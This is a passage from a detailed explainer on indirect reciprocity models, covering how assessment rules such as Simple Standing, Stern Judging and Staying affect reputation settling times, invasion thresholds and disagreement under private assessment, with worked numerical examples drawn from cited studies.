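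In the first model, observers see a donor's action with probability q, and otherwise the donor keeps the old label. This multiplies every rate of change by q, so reputations settle at the same level but take 1/q times as many turns as donor to get there. If observers see one action in ten, Simple Standing takes about 10 turns to settle and Image Scoring about 170.

The conditions for stable cooperation do not change when each action is seen only with probability q. A donor who refuses to help a good recipient then gets a bad label only with probability q. But the label lasts 1/q times as long, because the donor can lose it only through another action that somebody sees, and the two effects cancel. Kim and Murase prove this result for second-order and third-order rules under public assessment, and conjecture that it also holds for reputations with more than two values.

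The cancellation requires people to stay long enough to be observed again. Someone with a bad reputation has no reason to improve it if they expect to leave before the next observation. Kim and Murase conclude that q should not be too small where lives are short. They also point out that the result fails under private assessment, where less frequent observation makes people's opinions differ more.

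Faster updating of reputations can weaken the incentive to cooperate if donors can tell when they are being watched. In the model by Ohtsuki and colleagues, others always see public interactions but see private ones only some of the time, and donors know which kind they are in. Suppose that half of all interactions are public, that others see one in five of the private ones, and that b = 5 and c = 1. Others then see 60% of a person's actions on average, so a bad reputation lasts about 1.7 rounds. A donor who refuses to help a good recipient in private saves 1 but has a one-in-five chance of losing 5 per round for 1.7 rounds, an expected loss of about 1.7. Honesty is still the better choice, but not by much. If others saw only one in five of all actions, a bad reputation would last five rounds and the expected loss would be 5. Frequent public interactions therefore make cheating in private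 more tempting, because they let people repair their reputations quickly. In general, the honest strategy is stable when b/c is greater than the average chance of being seen divided by the chance of being seen in private.

In Kim and Murase's second model, observers reassess the donor after every action, but the recipient's label is available only with probability q. Otherwise, both donor and observers treat the recipient as unknown. They took this set-up from Nakamura and Masuda's *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*. Discriminators in a cooperative population help unknown recipients and earn a good label for it. Labels do not last longer to make up for the missing information. A good label brings more help than a bad one only when the donor knows it, so cooperation needs qb > c, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model.

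Yet the slow rules settle faster when some labels are unknown. Under Shunning, if donors and observers know the recipient's label only half the time, then in half of all meetings a discriminator can earn a good label whatever the recipient's past. With both error rates at 0.02, Kim and Murase's equation gives a settling time of 1.9 reassessments, down from 17, and a settled share of good reputations of 0.93, up from 0.34. Consistent with this, Nakamura and Masuda found that versions of Shunning can sustain cooperation when some labels are unknown, although the rule fails when all labels are known.

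### Recovering one step at a time

With only two labels, good and bad, a single act can take a person from bad to good. *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations* (Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda, 2012) added a neutral level between them. In the gradual version of its model, a favourable verdict moves the donor up one level and an unfavourable one moves them down one. A donor already at the top or bottom stays there if the verdict would move them further in that direction.

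A bad player then needs two favourable verdicts in a row to become good. If each verdict is favourable with probability Φ, this takes 1/Φ + 1/Φ² turns as donor on average. At Φ = 0.98, about the value Tanabe and colleagues find under the most cooperative rules, the wait is 2.1 turns, compared with 1.0 with two labels. Tanabe and colleagues also allow a reputation to stay unchanged with a fixed probability, whatever the verdict. Like unseen actions, this lengthens the wait without altering the settled shares.

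How much the slower recovery reduces cooperation depends on how the rule judges people who deal with neutral players, who have only partly recovered. Tanabe and colleagues compared gradual movement with a version in which a bad player who gets a favourable verdict jumps straight to good half the time. Both error rates were 0.02, and players helped only good recipients. Under a three-level form of Simple Standing, the jump made almost no difference, with about 94% cooperation either way. Under a rule that condemns anyone who meets a neutral recipient, as Shunning does with bad ones, each neutral player can lower others' reputations, and the jump raised cooperation from about 66% to 76%.

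Image Scoring benefits from gradual changes in reputation. A discriminator who refuses to help a bad recipient falls only from good to neutral. If other players help neutral recipients as well as good ones, the refuser still receives help and soon returns to good by helping someone. Defectors keep falling until they are bad. With errors of 2%, Tanabe and colleagues found stable populations with more than 94% cooperation under Image Scoring whenever b/c was above about 1.9.

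But players can exploit a reputation that falls slowly. A player who refuses to help whenever their own reputation is good, and helps otherwise, alternates between good and neutral. They receive help every time but give it only half the time, so the strategy invades. Under this rule, Tanabe and colleagues could keep it out by letting a good reputation drop straight to bad half the time, but making recovery faster did not help.

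In their model, reputations under Image Scoring can also settle at either of two levels. If half the players help good and neutral recipients while the other half help only good ones, nearly everyone can end up with a favourable reputation or nearly everyone with an unfavourable one, depending on their initial reputations.

Some evidence suggests that people do judge gradually. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked participants to rate donors in 18 scenarios. Helping raised a donor's rating by about one level and refusing lowered it by one, except that refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. When they simulated this rule with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation first stuck at about one third, in a population of players who helped only neutral recipients. It rose to nearly 100% after players who helped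 both good and neutral recipients took over. They assumed that reputations settle at every step, so the delay comes from the spread of strategies.

### Judging on several past acts

An observer who remembers several actions gives less weight to each new one. *Effect of memory, intolerance, and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020) presents a model in which discriminators score the recipient's last five actions as 1 or 0. Discriminators add 0.165 times the latest score to 0.835 times the average of all five, and help if the total is above a threshold. The weights come from an earlier experiment with people.

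Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A person with five bad actions on record who starts behaving well recovers in three turns, scoring 0.332 after one good action, 0.499 after two and 0.666 after three. A person with a perfect record also takes three bad actions to fall below the threshold, since their score after two is still 0.501. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, a person loses help after one bad action and needs five good actions to regain it. Within the five-turn window, a higher threshold therefore makes a good reputation quicker to lose and slower to recover.

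Xia and colleagues gave each player about 50 turns as donor per generation, ten times the length of the memory, so old records had time to drop out. In their simulations, Stern Judging produced the least cooperation of the four rules tested, the reverse of its usual ranking. The result doesn't show that the longer memory was responsible, because they never varied its length, and their players lived on a grid and dealt only with neighbours. Observers also judged each action by whether the recipient had helped or refused on their own last turn, not by the recipient's reputation. A player who justifiably refused to help therefore counted as a defector the next time, which removes much of the difference between Stern Judging and Image Scoring.

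The convergence proof by Morsky and colleagues applies to observers who judge on one action at a time. They report, from unpublished work, that reputations may not converge when observers use longer records and combine several actions.

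## How fast does cooperation spread from a minority?

Once reputations settle, they determine what each strategy earns, and the gap in earnings determines how fast people switch strategies. Cooperation has difficulty spreading when most people defect and only a minority discriminates. The minority spreads only if its share is above the invasion threshold. The assessment rule can change that threshold, and it strongly affects how fast the minority spreads once above it.

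### From reputations to a rate of growth

Suppose a share z of the population are discriminators, the rest are ALLD players, and everyone agrees on each player's reputation. Morsky and colleagues give the equilibrium reputations under each rule, and *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* gives the payoffs. Neither paper calculates how fast discriminators spread, so the rates below come from combining their equations, with b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.02.

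Count payoffs over one turn as donor and one as recipient. As before, g is the share of the whole population with a good reputation. Let h be the share of discriminators who are good minus the share of defectors who are good. Discriminators get more help than defectors because their reputations are better, which is worth bzh to them. They also bear the cost c whenever they meet a good recipient, which defectors never do. Since a fraction e₁ of attempts to help fail, the discriminators' lead over defectors is

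lead = (1 − e₁)(bzh − cg)

Under Image Scoring, Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, everyone gets a fresh label after each turn as donor. If the recipient was bad, discriminators and defectors both refused, so they get the same label. If the recipient was good, a discriminator gets a good label with probability ε = 0.9608 and a defector with probability e = 0.02. The two types therefore differ only after meeting someone good, which makes h equal to (ε − e)g, and the lead becomes

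lead = (1 − e₁) g [b(ε − e)z − c]

The part in square brackets is the same for all four rules and is positive when z, the share of discriminators, exceeds c/[b(ε − e)], or about 21%. A good reputation is worth b only if the next donor looks at reputations, as discriminators do, so it is worth bz on average. Below 21%, that is too little to make up for what a donor gives up to earn it.

The rule does affect g, which multiplies the whole expression. By the replicator equation, the discriminators' share, z, grows at a rate of z(1 − z) times their lead in payoff. The table gives the results when discriminators are 30% of the population. The last column shows how long they take to grow from 30% to 90%, in the replicator equation's units of time.

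| Assessment rule | Discriminators who are good | Defectors who are good | Whole population | Growth rate of z | Time from 30% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring, Shunning | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0.0024 | 52 |
| Simple Standing, Stern Judging | 97% | 42% | 58% | 0.049 | 3.1 |
| Staying | 96% | 2% | 30% | 0.23 | 1.4 |

Growth at this point is about 21 times faster under Simple Standing or Stern Judging than under Image Scoring or Shunning. Under the two slow rules, discriminators keep meeting defectors, refusing to help them and getting a bad label for it. Almost nobody has a good label, so discriminators rarely help anyone and earn nearly the same as defectors. Their strategy therefore spreads slowly by imitation. The difference shrinks as discriminators become common and more people have good labels, so reaching 90% takes only 17 times as long under the slow rules.

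Simple Standing and Stern Judging also give good labels to defectors who refuse to help other defectors. Discriminators therefore help some defectors, but they also meet many more recipients with good labels. By helping these recipients, discriminators can distinguish themselves from defectors.

A rule that makes the discriminators' share grow faster above the threshold also makes it shrink faster below it. When discriminators make up 10% of the population, their share shrinks about 24 times faster under Simple Standing or Stern Judging than under the two slow rules.

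These ratios are for populations without unconditional helpers (ALLC players). If ALLC players, discriminators and defectors each make up a third of the population, ALLC players keep their good labels under Image Scoring, and 49% of people are good, compared with 74% under Simple Standing. The discriminators' lead over defectors is then only about 1.5 times as large under Simple Standing as under Image Scoring. Cooperation still spreads slowly under Shunning, where about 5% of people are good, because ALLC players lose their good labels by helping defectors.

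### Why Staying needs so few discriminators

Because Staying ignores meetings with bad recipients, a person's label records what they did the last time they met someone good, however long ago that was. Discriminators are good with probability ε and defectors with probability e, so h is ε − e whatever the value of g. The lead is

lead = (1 − e₁)[b(ε − e)z − cg]

Discriminators now help only good recipients, who are rare among defectors, but they always get the full benefit of their reputation. Setting the lead to zero gives a threshold of ec/[(b − c)(ε − e)], or about 0.5%. At 30% discriminators, growth is about 4.6 times as fast as under Simple Standing, even though reputations settle more slowly.

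Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, introduced Staying under that name and derived both thresholds. They reasoned that observers may prefer not to judge someone who has dealt with a bad person, since any verdict is open to dispute. Their formulas match the ones above. Their example uses a much less favourable game, with b = 1.5, c = 1 and both error rates at 1%. The formulas then give a threshold of about 2% under Staying and 69% under the other four rules, though the paper's figure caption gives 66% for those four. They also show that Staying has the lower threshold whenever e is less than 1 − c/b, which at b/c = 5 means any error rate below 80%.

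If observers never assign a wrong label, the threshold under Staying falls to zero, and any number of discriminators can take over. Under the other four rules it never falls below c/b, however accurate the observers are. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that Staying is the most effective of the five rules at getting cooperation started.

That conclusion depends heavily on reputations settling before anyone reconsiders their strategy. Sasaki and colleagues assume that each person plays infinitely many rounds in a lifetime. In a population of defectors where 2% of people have a good label by mistake, a new discriminator with a bad label meets a good recipient on average only once in 50 turns as donor. Until then, observers cannot distinguish the newcomer from a defector. If people live for 50 turns or reconsider after 20, many discriminators will never receive the benefit assumed in calculating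 the 0.5% threshold.

A small minority also grows slowly at first. Starting from 1%, discriminators under Staying take about 40 units of time to reach 90%, and 39 of those units pass before they reach 30%. Under the other four rules, a 1% minority dies out.

### How a rise can end in collapse

Once discriminators have beaten the defectors, they still have to hold out against ALLC players. Helping everyone costs more than helping only good people, by c for each bad recipient. In return, ALLC players may have better reputations. If k is the share of ALLC players who are good minus the share of discriminators who are good, the lead of ALLC over discriminators is

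lead = (1 − e₁)[bzk − c(1 − g)]

Substituting the settled reputations gives a different result for each way of judging those who help people with bad reputations. The last column shows how much a single ALLC player gains or loses relative to the discriminators who make up the rest of the population.

| Assessment rule | Lead of ALLC over discriminators, divided by (1 − e₁) | Lead when nearly all discriminate |
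|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | (1 − g)[b(ε − e)z − c] | +2.40 |
| Shunning | −(1 − g)c | −0.65 |
| Simple Standing | −(1 − g)c | −0.04 |
| Staying | −(1 − g)c | −0.04 |
| Stern Judging | −(1 − g)[b(ε − e)z + c] | −0.22 |

Under Image Scoring, the expression in square brackets is the same as before, so players who always cooperate (ALLC) do better than discriminators exactly when discriminators do better than defectors. This is Leimar and Hammerstein's objection in terms of payoffs. Under the other four rules, discriminators always do better than ALLC players.

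Under Image Scoring, discriminators can therefore take over the population and then lose most of their share to the ALLC players they protect. Suppose that 1% of the population switches to ALLC after discriminators have taken over. The ALLC share reaches 50% in about 10 units of time, compared with the 52 that discriminators needed to grow from 30% to 90%. Cooperation rises from 33% when everyone discriminates to about 97% when ALLC players make up 79% of the population. At that point discriminators are back down to 21%, the value of z at which the brackets equal zero, and all three strategies earn the same payoff.

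As long as discriminators make up 21% of the population, defectors earn the same as ALLC players and can replace them by chance. In the equations, selection corrects small departures from that 21% share until defectors reach about 52% of the population. Beyond that point, a small drop in the number of discriminators grows until everyone defects. Sasaki and colleagues find the same line of mixtures with equal earnings under Image Scoring, but not under any of the other four rules.

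The other rules are not equally safe from this. Under Simple Standing and Staying, an ALLC player in a population of discriminators loses only 0.04 per round, because hardly anyone is bad and so the ALLC player helps only slightly more often than a discriminator does. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh so small a loss. Under Stern Judging, the loss is nearly six times as large. The low threshold under Staying does not help here, because it applies when the rest of the population are defectors. If the rest are ALLC players, most people are good, and discriminators must make up about 20% of the population to keep defectors out, almost the same as under Simple Standing.

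### Neighbours on a ring

In the calculations so far, anyone can meet or copy anyone else. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) instead simulates 400 players on a ring who play with and copy only their nearest neighbours, from 2 neighbours each up to everyone. In each generation, every player started with a good reputation and was a donor 50 times, and all errors had a probability of 1%. Each player was then compared with a random neighbour, and was more likely to copy that neighbour the more the neighbour had earned. 1% of players picked a strategy at random.

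With public assessment and a large enough benefit, Stern Judging and Simple Standing led to almost full cooperation among discriminators. Discriminators also took over under Shunning, but cooperation never exceeded about 60%. The good reputations at the start of each generation may have raised even that figure. With 1% errors, reputations among discriminators take about 34 turns to settle under Shunning, and a generation lasts only 50 turns. In a population without neighbourhoods, the share of good people would average about two thirds over those 50 turns, twice the settled level. Sasaki and colleagues themselves note that cooperation under Shunning can take a long time to decline.

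Image Scoring produced the cycle expected from the payoffs, in which clusters of discriminators replaced clusters of defectors, ALLC players replaced the discriminators, and defectors replaced the ALLC players. Because these changes happened in different places at different times, the population as a whole kept cooperating, in up to about 80% of interactions. When the researchers removed ALLC players, discriminators took over completely but cooperated less, because they kept refusing to help one another. When each player had very many neighbours, the clusters and cooperation both disappeared.

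Neighbourhoods help Image Scoring by keeping its collapses local, but they don't sustain cooperation without reputations. A population of only ALLC and ALLD players ended up defecting however many neighbours each player had.

The simulations provide little evidence about speed, because they ran for a fixed 500 generations and the paper reports how much people cooperated, not how many generations it took to get there. They also don't test whether a small minority can invade, because each strategy started with about a third of the population. By the formula for populations without neighbourhoods, a third is already above the threshold once b is more than about three times c.

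### Payoffs that change with the environment

The threshold also assumes that helping always costs the same. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, the costs depend on a shared resource such as a fish stock, whose state n runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (abundant). At n = 1 the game is the ordinary donation game. At n = 0 helping costs nothing and refusing costs c, on the reasoning that restraint becomes necessary for survival when the resource is nearly gone. In between, the net cost of helping is (2n − 1)c, so the invasion threshold becomes

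z = (2n − 1)c / [b(ε − e)]

With a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5, the threshold falls from 21% at n = 1 to 11% at n = 0.75 and disappears at n = 0.5.

The resource in turn recovers when people cooperate often enough and declines when they don't. A population of defectors depletes the resource until n drops below one half, after which even a tiny minority of discriminators earns more than the defectors. With b = 3 and a resource that recovers when more than a quarter of interactions end in help, populations under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning all came to consist entirely of discriminators, whatever their starting mix.

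Image Scoring did not benefit in the same way. Some populations settled on a mixture of discriminators and ALLC players, while others fluctuated for a long time and then ended in universal defection. The changing resource lowers the barrier that discriminators face against defectors, but ALLC players still have an advantage over discriminators when resources are plentiful.

The environmental study does not report how long populations take to reach cooperation. A parameter for how quickly the resource responds changes how long the process takes, usually without changing the outcome. But the study's payoff equations show that the speed still differs between rules. At n = 0, with c = 1 and the study's error rates of 2%, a very small minority of discriminators among defectors grows at a rate of 0.49 times its own size under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and 0.02 times under Image Scoring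 and Shunning. The growth rate is still proportional to the number of good people.

How far this applies outside the model depends on whether scarcity really makes refusing to help the costly choice. If scarcity instead made people more reluctant to give, the net cost of helping and the threshold would both rise as the resource declined.

### Learning by trial and error

People may also learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* using Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each player estimates the long-term payoff from helping and from refusing, for each combination of their own and the other person's reputation. Players usually choose the action with the higher estimate but sometimes choose at random, and they adjust their estimates after seeing the result.

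The estimates count a payoff in the next round as worth γ times the same payoff now, where γ is between 0 and 1. When everyone knows all reputations and players rarely experiment, Geng and colleagues show that cooperation is stable under each of the leading eight if

γ > c/b

A player who refuses to help a good recipient saves c now but loses b in the next round. At b/c = 5, cooperation therefore lasts only if players value the next round at more than a fifth of the present one. This condition is the same for all eight norms, so it can't be used to rank Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Staying. It also applies only to a population that already cooperates, so it doesn't replace the invasion threshold.

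For Image Scoring, Geng and colleagues obtain the condition γq > c/b, where q is the chance that a player knows the other's reputation. But they assume that everyone refuses bad recipients, and let players learn only how to treat good ones. This rules out ALLC, the strategy that undermines discriminators under Image Scoring. The result therefore shows that learners can come to prefer discriminating over always defecting, which was already possible under Image Scoring, but not that discriminators can withstand ALLC.

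In simulations, players who started out preferring to defect learned to cooperate under each of the leading eight. Geng and colleagues attribute such shifts to chance, because players learn from small samples of encounters, and an unusual sample can make helping look better than it has been. They tested this in a different game, the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and found that players moved from defection to cooperation faster when samples were smaller. They do not compare how long learning takes under different assessment rules.

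Other work suggests that this kind of learning is harder than those simulations imply. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) put a single learner into a population that already followed a version of Simple Standing or Stern Judging, where contributions could range from nothing to the full amount. Four existing learning methods ended up giving everyone the same amount whenever the task required telling good recipients from bad. The reward for helping arrives late and through third parties, so the learners could not connect it to their own actions. A method that traced how each action would change others' opinions, and how those opinions would affect its own later payoffs, reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark.

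Lin and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which Q-learners learned to cooperate only when the researchers added players with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward. Geng and colleagues' Image Scoring simulation turned out differently, perhaps partly because its players experimented all the time at first and only gradually stopped. In the early rounds they helped about half of the good recipients they met, so players were often helped before they settled on a strategy, unlike a lone discriminator among defectors.

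## What happens when each person keeps a private opinion?

When opinions are private, a model records them in an image matrix, which has a row for each person who judges and a column for each person they judge. Suppose that Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave are all discriminators and start out thinking well of everyone, including themselves. Bob helps Carol, but Dave mistakes the help for a refusal and labels Bob bad. The image matrix then looks like this:

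| Opinion held by | Of Ann | Of Bob | Of Carol | Of Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Bob | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Carol | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Dave | Good | **Bad** | Good | Good |

Under public assessment, all the labels in a column would match, so four labels would describe the whole group. With private opinions, the group has 16 separate labels and 65,536 possible matrices. A group of 50 has 2,500 labels. Hilbe and colleagues simulate groups of that size because there are too many possible matrices to calculate with directly.

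### One mistake among four people

Suppose everyone sees every action from now on and nobody makes another mistake. In the next encounter, one of the four is the donor and one of the other three is the recipient, so there are 12 equally likely pairings.

| Next encounter | Pairings | Under Simple Standing | Under Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob helps someone | 3 | Dave labels Bob good again | Dave labels Bob good again |
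| Ann or Carol helps Bob | 2 | Nothing changes | Dave labels the helper bad |
| Dave refuses to help Bob | 1 | The other three label Dave bad | The other three label Dave bad |
| Any other pairing | 6 | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Under Simple Standing, three pairings end the disagreement and one adds to it. Under Stern Judging, three end it and three add to it, because Dave also thinks badly of anyone who helps Bob. In a group of 50, the odds that the disagreement ends rather than grows rise to 49 to 1 under Simple Standing but remain even under Stern Judging.

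Suppose that Ann helps Bob under Stern Judging. Dave sees her action correctly, but because he already thinks Bob is bad, he now thinks Ann is bad too. He will refuse to help either of them, and he will label Carol bad if she helps either. Four pairings would now remove one of his bad opinions, and four would create new disagreement. The odds stay even however far the disagreement spreads, so the group drifts at random until either everyone thinks well of everyone again, or Dave thinks the other three are bad and they all think he is bad. A group of four ends up split like this one time in four. The split then lasts until somebody makes a new mistake. When Ann helps Carol, for example, Bob still thinks Ann is good because he thinks Carol is good, while Dave still thinks Ann is bad because he thinks Carol is bad.

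Larger groups can divide in many more ways. *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs* (2024) compares such divisions to Fritz Heider's balance theory in psychology, which holds that people try to keep their likes and dislikes consistent, as in "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". It proves that as the group grows, Stern Judging almost always divides it into two mutually hostile camps.

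### Why opinions under Stern Judging become coin tosses

*Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) models a very large population where everyone uses Stern Judging. Each person sees a fraction q of all actions and assigns the wrong label with probability e. In the long run, exactly half of people's opinions of one another are good. This holds for any error rate above zero, and also without errors if people miss some of the actions.

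The argument is short when everyone sees every action. Let A be the chance that two people have the same opinion of a third. If two observers agree about a recipient, they will also agree about the donor, provided that both judge correctly or both make a mistake. If they disagree about the recipient, they will agree about the donor only if exactly one of them makes a mistake. Once opinions have settled,

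A = A[(1 − e)² + e²] + (1 − A) × 2e(1 − e)

The only solution is A = 1/2, whatever the value of e. The donor's action does not appear in the equation because two people who disagree about the recipient give the donor opposite labels whether the donor helps or refuses. Errors aside, an observer calls a donor good only if the observer and the donor agree about the recipient, so the share of good opinions is also one half.

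Uchida and Sasaki conclude that Stern Judging fails because it cannot repair disagreements between observers. The rule passes on agreement and disagreement equally well, and mistakes turn each into the other, so neither can stay in the majority.

Fewer mistakes only delay the collapse. By the same equation, agreement falls towards one half at a rate of 4e(1 − e) per turn as donor. With 1% errors, the gap between agreement and one half shrinks to 37% of its initial size after each player has had about 25 turns as donor. With 0.1% errors, this takes about 250 turns each. A population that starts in full agreement can therefore cooperate well for a long time before cooperation breaks down. In a simulation with 100 players, 1% errors and 99% of actions seen, Uchida and Sasaki found that players still agreed about nearly everyone after 50 encounters. After 5,000 encounters, or 50 turns each as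 donor, the image matrix showed no pattern.

Two assessment rules can produce the same share of good opinions but different levels of agreement about who is good. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, calculated how many people think well of each individual when everyone is a discriminator. Under Stern Judging, about half the population considers any given person good, with the same variation that coin tosses would produce. Under Image Scoring, half of all opinions are also good, but people mostly agree about who is good. If observers assign the wrong label 10% of the time, half the population is considered good by 90% of people, and the other half by only 10%. Discriminators can therefore use reputations under Image Scoring but not under Stern Judging.

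Simple Standing gives most people a good reputation and a few people a very bad one. When donors also take the wrong action 10% of the time, the formulas predict that about 71% of people fall in the top group, each approved of by nine in ten observers. Another 13% or so are each approved of by only 18% of observers. These are mostly donors who refused to help someone popular, either by accident or because they were among the few who thought that person was bad. Everyone else sees the refusal as unjustified. A donor who misjudges someone can therefore lose their own good reputation, but nearly all observers approve of the donor again the next time they help anyone.

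### How long does one disagreement last?

Hilbe and colleagues solved the problem of Dave's mistake for groups of any size and all of the leading eight, assuming that everyone sees every action and that no further mistakes occur. The table gives results for 50 people, counting each encounter between a donor and a recipient as one round. The times are averages over the cases where the group recovers. For L2, L4, L5 and L7, the times come from evaluating the transition probabilities and bounds in the paper's supplement.

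| Norms | Chance of full recovery | Average time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (Simple Standing) | 100% | 49 to 57 rounds |
| L4, L7 (Staying) | Almost 100% | About 50 rounds |
| L2 (Consistent Standing), L5 | 100% | About 140 to 160 rounds |
| L6 (Stern Judging), L8 (Judging) | 98% | 175 rounds |

Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, the group usually recovers as soon as the misjudged person is next chosen as donor, which takes about 50 rounds. L4 and Staying can leave the group permanently split, but the chance is negligible in a group of 50 because it requires a very unlikely series of encounters.

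Under the other four norms, a person who helps the misjudged player gets a bad label from the observer who made the mistake. The odds of the group returning to agreement therefore start out even under L2, L5 and Stern Judging. But under L2 and L5, a bad person can also regain a good label by helping another bad person. As more people look bad to the mistaken observer, more of them can recover this way, so the group always returns to agreement. Under Stern Judging and L8, a bad person who helps another bad person gets another bad label, and one group in 50 ends up permanently split.

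The 98% chance of recovery applies only if no other mistake happens first. In the evolutionary simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, about 45 of the 50 players learn of each action, and each of them misperceives it 5% of the time. That produces more than two new mistakes per round, or over 100 in the time that Simple Standing takes to recover from one. For each disagreement to be resolved before the next arises, observers would have to make fewer than about one mistake in 2,500 observations under Simple Standing, and one in 8,750 under Stern Judging. When mistakes are more frequent, the outcome depends on whether many small disagreements tend to shrink or grow.

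### When do small disagreements shrink?

In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) addressed this question with a model in which opinions and help can take any value from 0 to 1. An observer's new opinion of a donor is a function α(x, y, z), where x is the observer's current opinion of the donor, y is how much the donor helped, and z is the observer's opinion of the recipient. How much a donor helps is a function β of the donor's opinions of themselves and of the recipient. If every opinion is 1, everyone helps fully and every opinion stays at 1.

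Suppose that every opinion falls short of 1 by a small amount δ. Let A_x, A_y and A_z be the slopes of α near full cooperation, meaning how strongly the new opinion responds to each of its three inputs. Let B_x and B_y be the slopes of β for the donor's opinions of themselves and of the recipient. The new opinion then falls short for three reasons:

- The donor's current reputation is slightly low, which takes off A_xδ.
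- The donor gives (B_x + B_y)δ less than full help, which takes off A_y(B_x + B_y)δ.
- The recipient's reputation is slightly low, which takes off A_zδ.

This new shortfall replaces the old one whenever the observer sees the donor act, which happens with probability q. With time measured in turns as donor per person,

dδ/dt = qQδ, where Q = A_x + A_z + A_y(B_x + B_y) − 1

Small disagreements shrink if Q is negative and grow if Q is positive, but Q does not determine the outcome if it is exactly zero. Real shortfalls are uneven, so Lee and colleagues also calculated what happens to every other pattern in groups of two to five. The even pattern was always the hardest to recover from, and they conjecture that the same is true in larger groups.

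To apply this to the leading eight, they drew straight lines between the labels each norm assigns when everything is either 0 or 1. For Simple Standing this gives α = yz − z + 1, and for Stern Judging α = 2yz − y − z + 1. Discriminators give help equal to the recipient's reputation. The slopes follow from these formulas. (The caption of one graph in the paper misprints those for Simple Standing, but its table of the leading eight gives the right ones.)

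| Norm | A_x | A_y | A_z | B_x | B_y | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stern Judging | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under Simple Standing, a donor who thinks slightly less of the recipient gives slightly less help, and observers think less of the donor by the same amount, so the shortfall doesn't grow as it passes from recipient to donor. Under Stern Judging, observers mark the donor down twice, once for giving less than full help and once for helping someone who is not fully good. With q = 1, a small shortfall therefore doubles about every 0.7 turns. Using the full formula for Stern Judging instead of the slopes gives dδ/dt = qδ(1 − 2δ), and growth stops when the average opinion reaches one half, the same level that Uchida and Sasaki found.

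The leading eight have the same slopes except for A_z, which depends on whether a good person can help a bad one without blame. A_z and Q are both 0 if they can (L1, L3, L4 and L7) and both 1 if they can't (L2, L5, L6 and L8). This is for the same reason that Ann's help for Bob was so harmful in the four-person example. When helping a bad person is blameless, two observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about a donor who helps.

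A value of zero does not show whether disagreements shrink. In *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek (2022) included the smaller terms that the first calculation leaves out. Under Simple Standing they found dδ/dt = −qδ², so disagreements shrink, but more slowly as they get smaller. With q = 1, reducing a shortfall from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 10 turns per person, and from 0.01 to 0.005 takes 100. Disagreements shrink twice as fast under L1, because two bad people help each other under that rule. For L4, Staying and Image Scoring, these terms also cancel. In simulations, shortfalls under L4 shrank extremely slowly, and those under Staying and Image Scoring did not disappear.

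In both versions of the calculation, q multiplies the whole rate of change, so it affects the speed of change but not its direction. If observers see one action in ten, disagreements take ten times as long to heal under Simple Standing and ten times as long to grow under Stern Judging. This is true of average opinions. In a real group, people miss different actions by chance, and someone who missed the latest one may still hold an outdated opinion. Unseen actions can therefore create new disagreements, which is why they are enough to undermine Stern Judging in Uchida and Sasaki's model.

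The 2021 paper also asks whether a slightly different norm can spread. When everyone cooperates and the conditions for its calculation hold, people who judge a little more harshly or help a little less earn less than the rest if

b/c > (1 − A_x)/(A_yB_y)

For Simple Standing, the right-hand side is 1, so any benefit larger than the cost is enough. The condition does not depend on the chance of seeing an action, unlike Nowak and Sigmund's condition q > c/b. In a simulation where half the players used a slightly harsher version of Simple Standing, the harsher half fell behind once each player had been the donor roughly ten or more times. The result covers only small departures from the norm, so it does not apply to players who always cooperate (ALLC) or always defect (ALLD).

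### Who gets a good name in a mixed population?

Hilbe and colleagues first tested each of the leading eight norms in a population of 30 players who followed it, 30 ALLC players and 30 ALLD players. Strategies stayed fixed for two million rounds. The table shows how often each norm's followers considered each type of player good, averaged over the second half of the run.

| Norm | Opinion of one another | Opinion of ALLC | Opinion of ALLD |
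|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 97% | 8% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 57% | 63% | 10% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 90% | 96% | 31% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| L7 (Staying) | 86% | 95% | 5% |
| L8 (Judging) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Followers of Stern Judging could not tell one another from defectors. Under L8, everyone thought everyone was bad, so followers of the norm never helped.

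Defectors did fairly well under L3, L4 and L5. Under these rules, as under Stern Judging, defectors can improve their reputations by refusing to help one another, which they do more often as their numbers grow. Such refusals don't improve their reputations under L1, L2 or Staying.

Under private assessment, players who always cooperate (ALLC) have better reputations than discriminators, who follow the norm, under every norm except L8. When discriminators disagree about a recipient, those who refuse to help risk looking bad to the others. ALLC players avoid this risk because they never refuse. Under public assessment, Simple Standing and Staying gave ALLC players no such advantage over discriminators.

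### Which norms take over, and which ones last?

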